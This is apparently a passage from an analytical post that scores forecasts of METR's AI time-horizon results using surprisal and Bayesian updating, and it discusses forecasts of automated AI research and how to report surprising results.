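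If a working week means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the result is at the 81st percentile of Cotra's January forecast, with a z-score of 0.9. A figure within 10% of 40 hours had a surprisal of 3.4 bits, slightly less than the 3.6 bits expected under the forecast. The forecast looks reasonable by this measure, although Cotra had called it much too conservative in March.

The March guess looks too high so far. Cotra didn't give a median or a range for it, but if we assume a median of 100 hours and the same spread as in January, a reading of 40 hours would be 2.3 times as probable under the January forecast as under the March one. This is weak evidence against the March guess, and the year isn't over.

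The comparison also assumes that the new figure measures the same thing as the old ones, which is doubtful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models tend to do worse on open-ended work, so the same model might have a longer horizon on the kind of tasks Cotra had in mind. METR's previous change of task suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Cotra's median and a working week differ by 67%, which is not much more than either of those changes.

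The right update also depends on how noisy the measurement is. The table shows the new median and the Bayesian surprise for readings of 40 and 100 hours, treating the January forecast as a forecast of the true horizon.

| Noise (natural logs) | Gain | Median after 40 hours | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Median after 100 hours | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 38 hours | 1.4 | 86 hours | 4.4 |
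| 0.37 | 0.71 | 35 hours | 0.7 | 66 hours | 2.6 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 30 hours | 0.2 | 46 hours | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 27 hours | 0.06 | 34 hours | 0.3 |

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implied noise of 0.37 after METR added more long tasks. This is close to the error Kwa describes as typical of earlier models, about a factor of two in each direction. With noise of 0.64, a 40-hour reading barely changes the forecast, but with noise of 0.2 the same reading produces a larger Bayesian surprise than a 100-hour reading does with noise of 0.64. Of the 1.4 bits in that 40-hour surprise, about 1.0 comes from the forecaster becoming more certain and 0.4 from the change in the median.

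### Why the chance of automation stayed near 10%

In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, with no people needed to come up with ideas or carry them out. In March, Cotra still put the chance at about 10%, even though the time horizon estimate had more than quadrupled.

Cotra's main reason was that AI research takes judgement and creativity as well as software engineering, and AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity. Even predicting that software engineering would be fully automated within the year required an aggressive reading of the evidence. Cotra thought that full automation of AI research was much more likely over the next three to five years. But there was no longer a solid trend that could be extrapolated to rule it out in 2026.

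The evidence about time horizons may have had more effect than the unchanged figure suggests. After the January forecast, other forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress, told Cotra that 10% seemed a bit high. In March, Cotra wrote that the figure seemed about right "again". If the other forecasters' doubts had lowered the probability to 6%, for example, evidence 1.7 times as likely with automation as without it would have raised it back to 10%. The Bayesian surprise would still be only 0.02 bits.

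Later tests mostly supported the distinction between completing long tasks and having good judgement. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its September observations, METR (2026) also thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

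METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster interested in automated research could learn more from results like these than from another doubling of the time horizon. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Cotra considered so important, is even more relevant to automated research.

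### How to report a surprising release

Most of the difficulties in this case come from information that nobody wrote down in January. Before a release, a forecaster should record:

1. The exact quantity, including the version of the test, the scoring rule and the closing date. The forecaster should say whether the forecast is of the published figure or of the true value, and what happens if the evaluator replaces the test.
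2. At least three percentiles, the scale, and the probability of one extreme result, such as a horizon above 100 hours. The extreme result helps to show how heavy the tails are.
3. The competing hypotheses, their probabilities, and the probability of the result under each. For a trend, it is enough to answer one question: "If the result is twice my median, what will my new median be?" Someone who would move from 24 hours to 33 has a gain of about 0.46.
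4. The width of the band for calculating surprisal, and the chance that the measurement is faulty.
5. The probability of any broader outcome that the result is supposed to inform, such as automated AI research by a certain date.

Once the result is known, the report should give the measured value with its interval, the z-score and percentile, and the surprisal next to its expected value. It should then give the old and new beliefs and the Bayesian surprise, naming the direction of the divergence, for at least two plausible levels of noise. If the forecaster named competing hypotheses, the report should also give the weight of evidence between them. It should state any change in the broader probability separately. Finally, it should list the assumptions about the shape of the curve, the noise and whether the test is still comparable, along with any other evidence that influenced the new forecast.

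For METR's November figure, a short report could read:

We take the result to be 40 hours, which is at the 81st percentile of the January forecast (z = 0.9 on a log scale). A result within 10% of that had a surprisal of 3.4 bits, close to the 3.6 bits the forecaster should have expected. The Bayesian surprise depends on how noisy the measurement was. If the forecast was of the true horizon and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.64 in natural logs, the median rises from 24 hours to 30, and the Bayesian surprise is 0.2 bits, measured from posterior to prior. If the standard deviation was 0.37, the median rises to 35 hours and the Bayesian surprise is 0.7 bits. These figures assume that the forecast was log-normal and that the test was comparable with January's. The second assumption is doubtful because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks.
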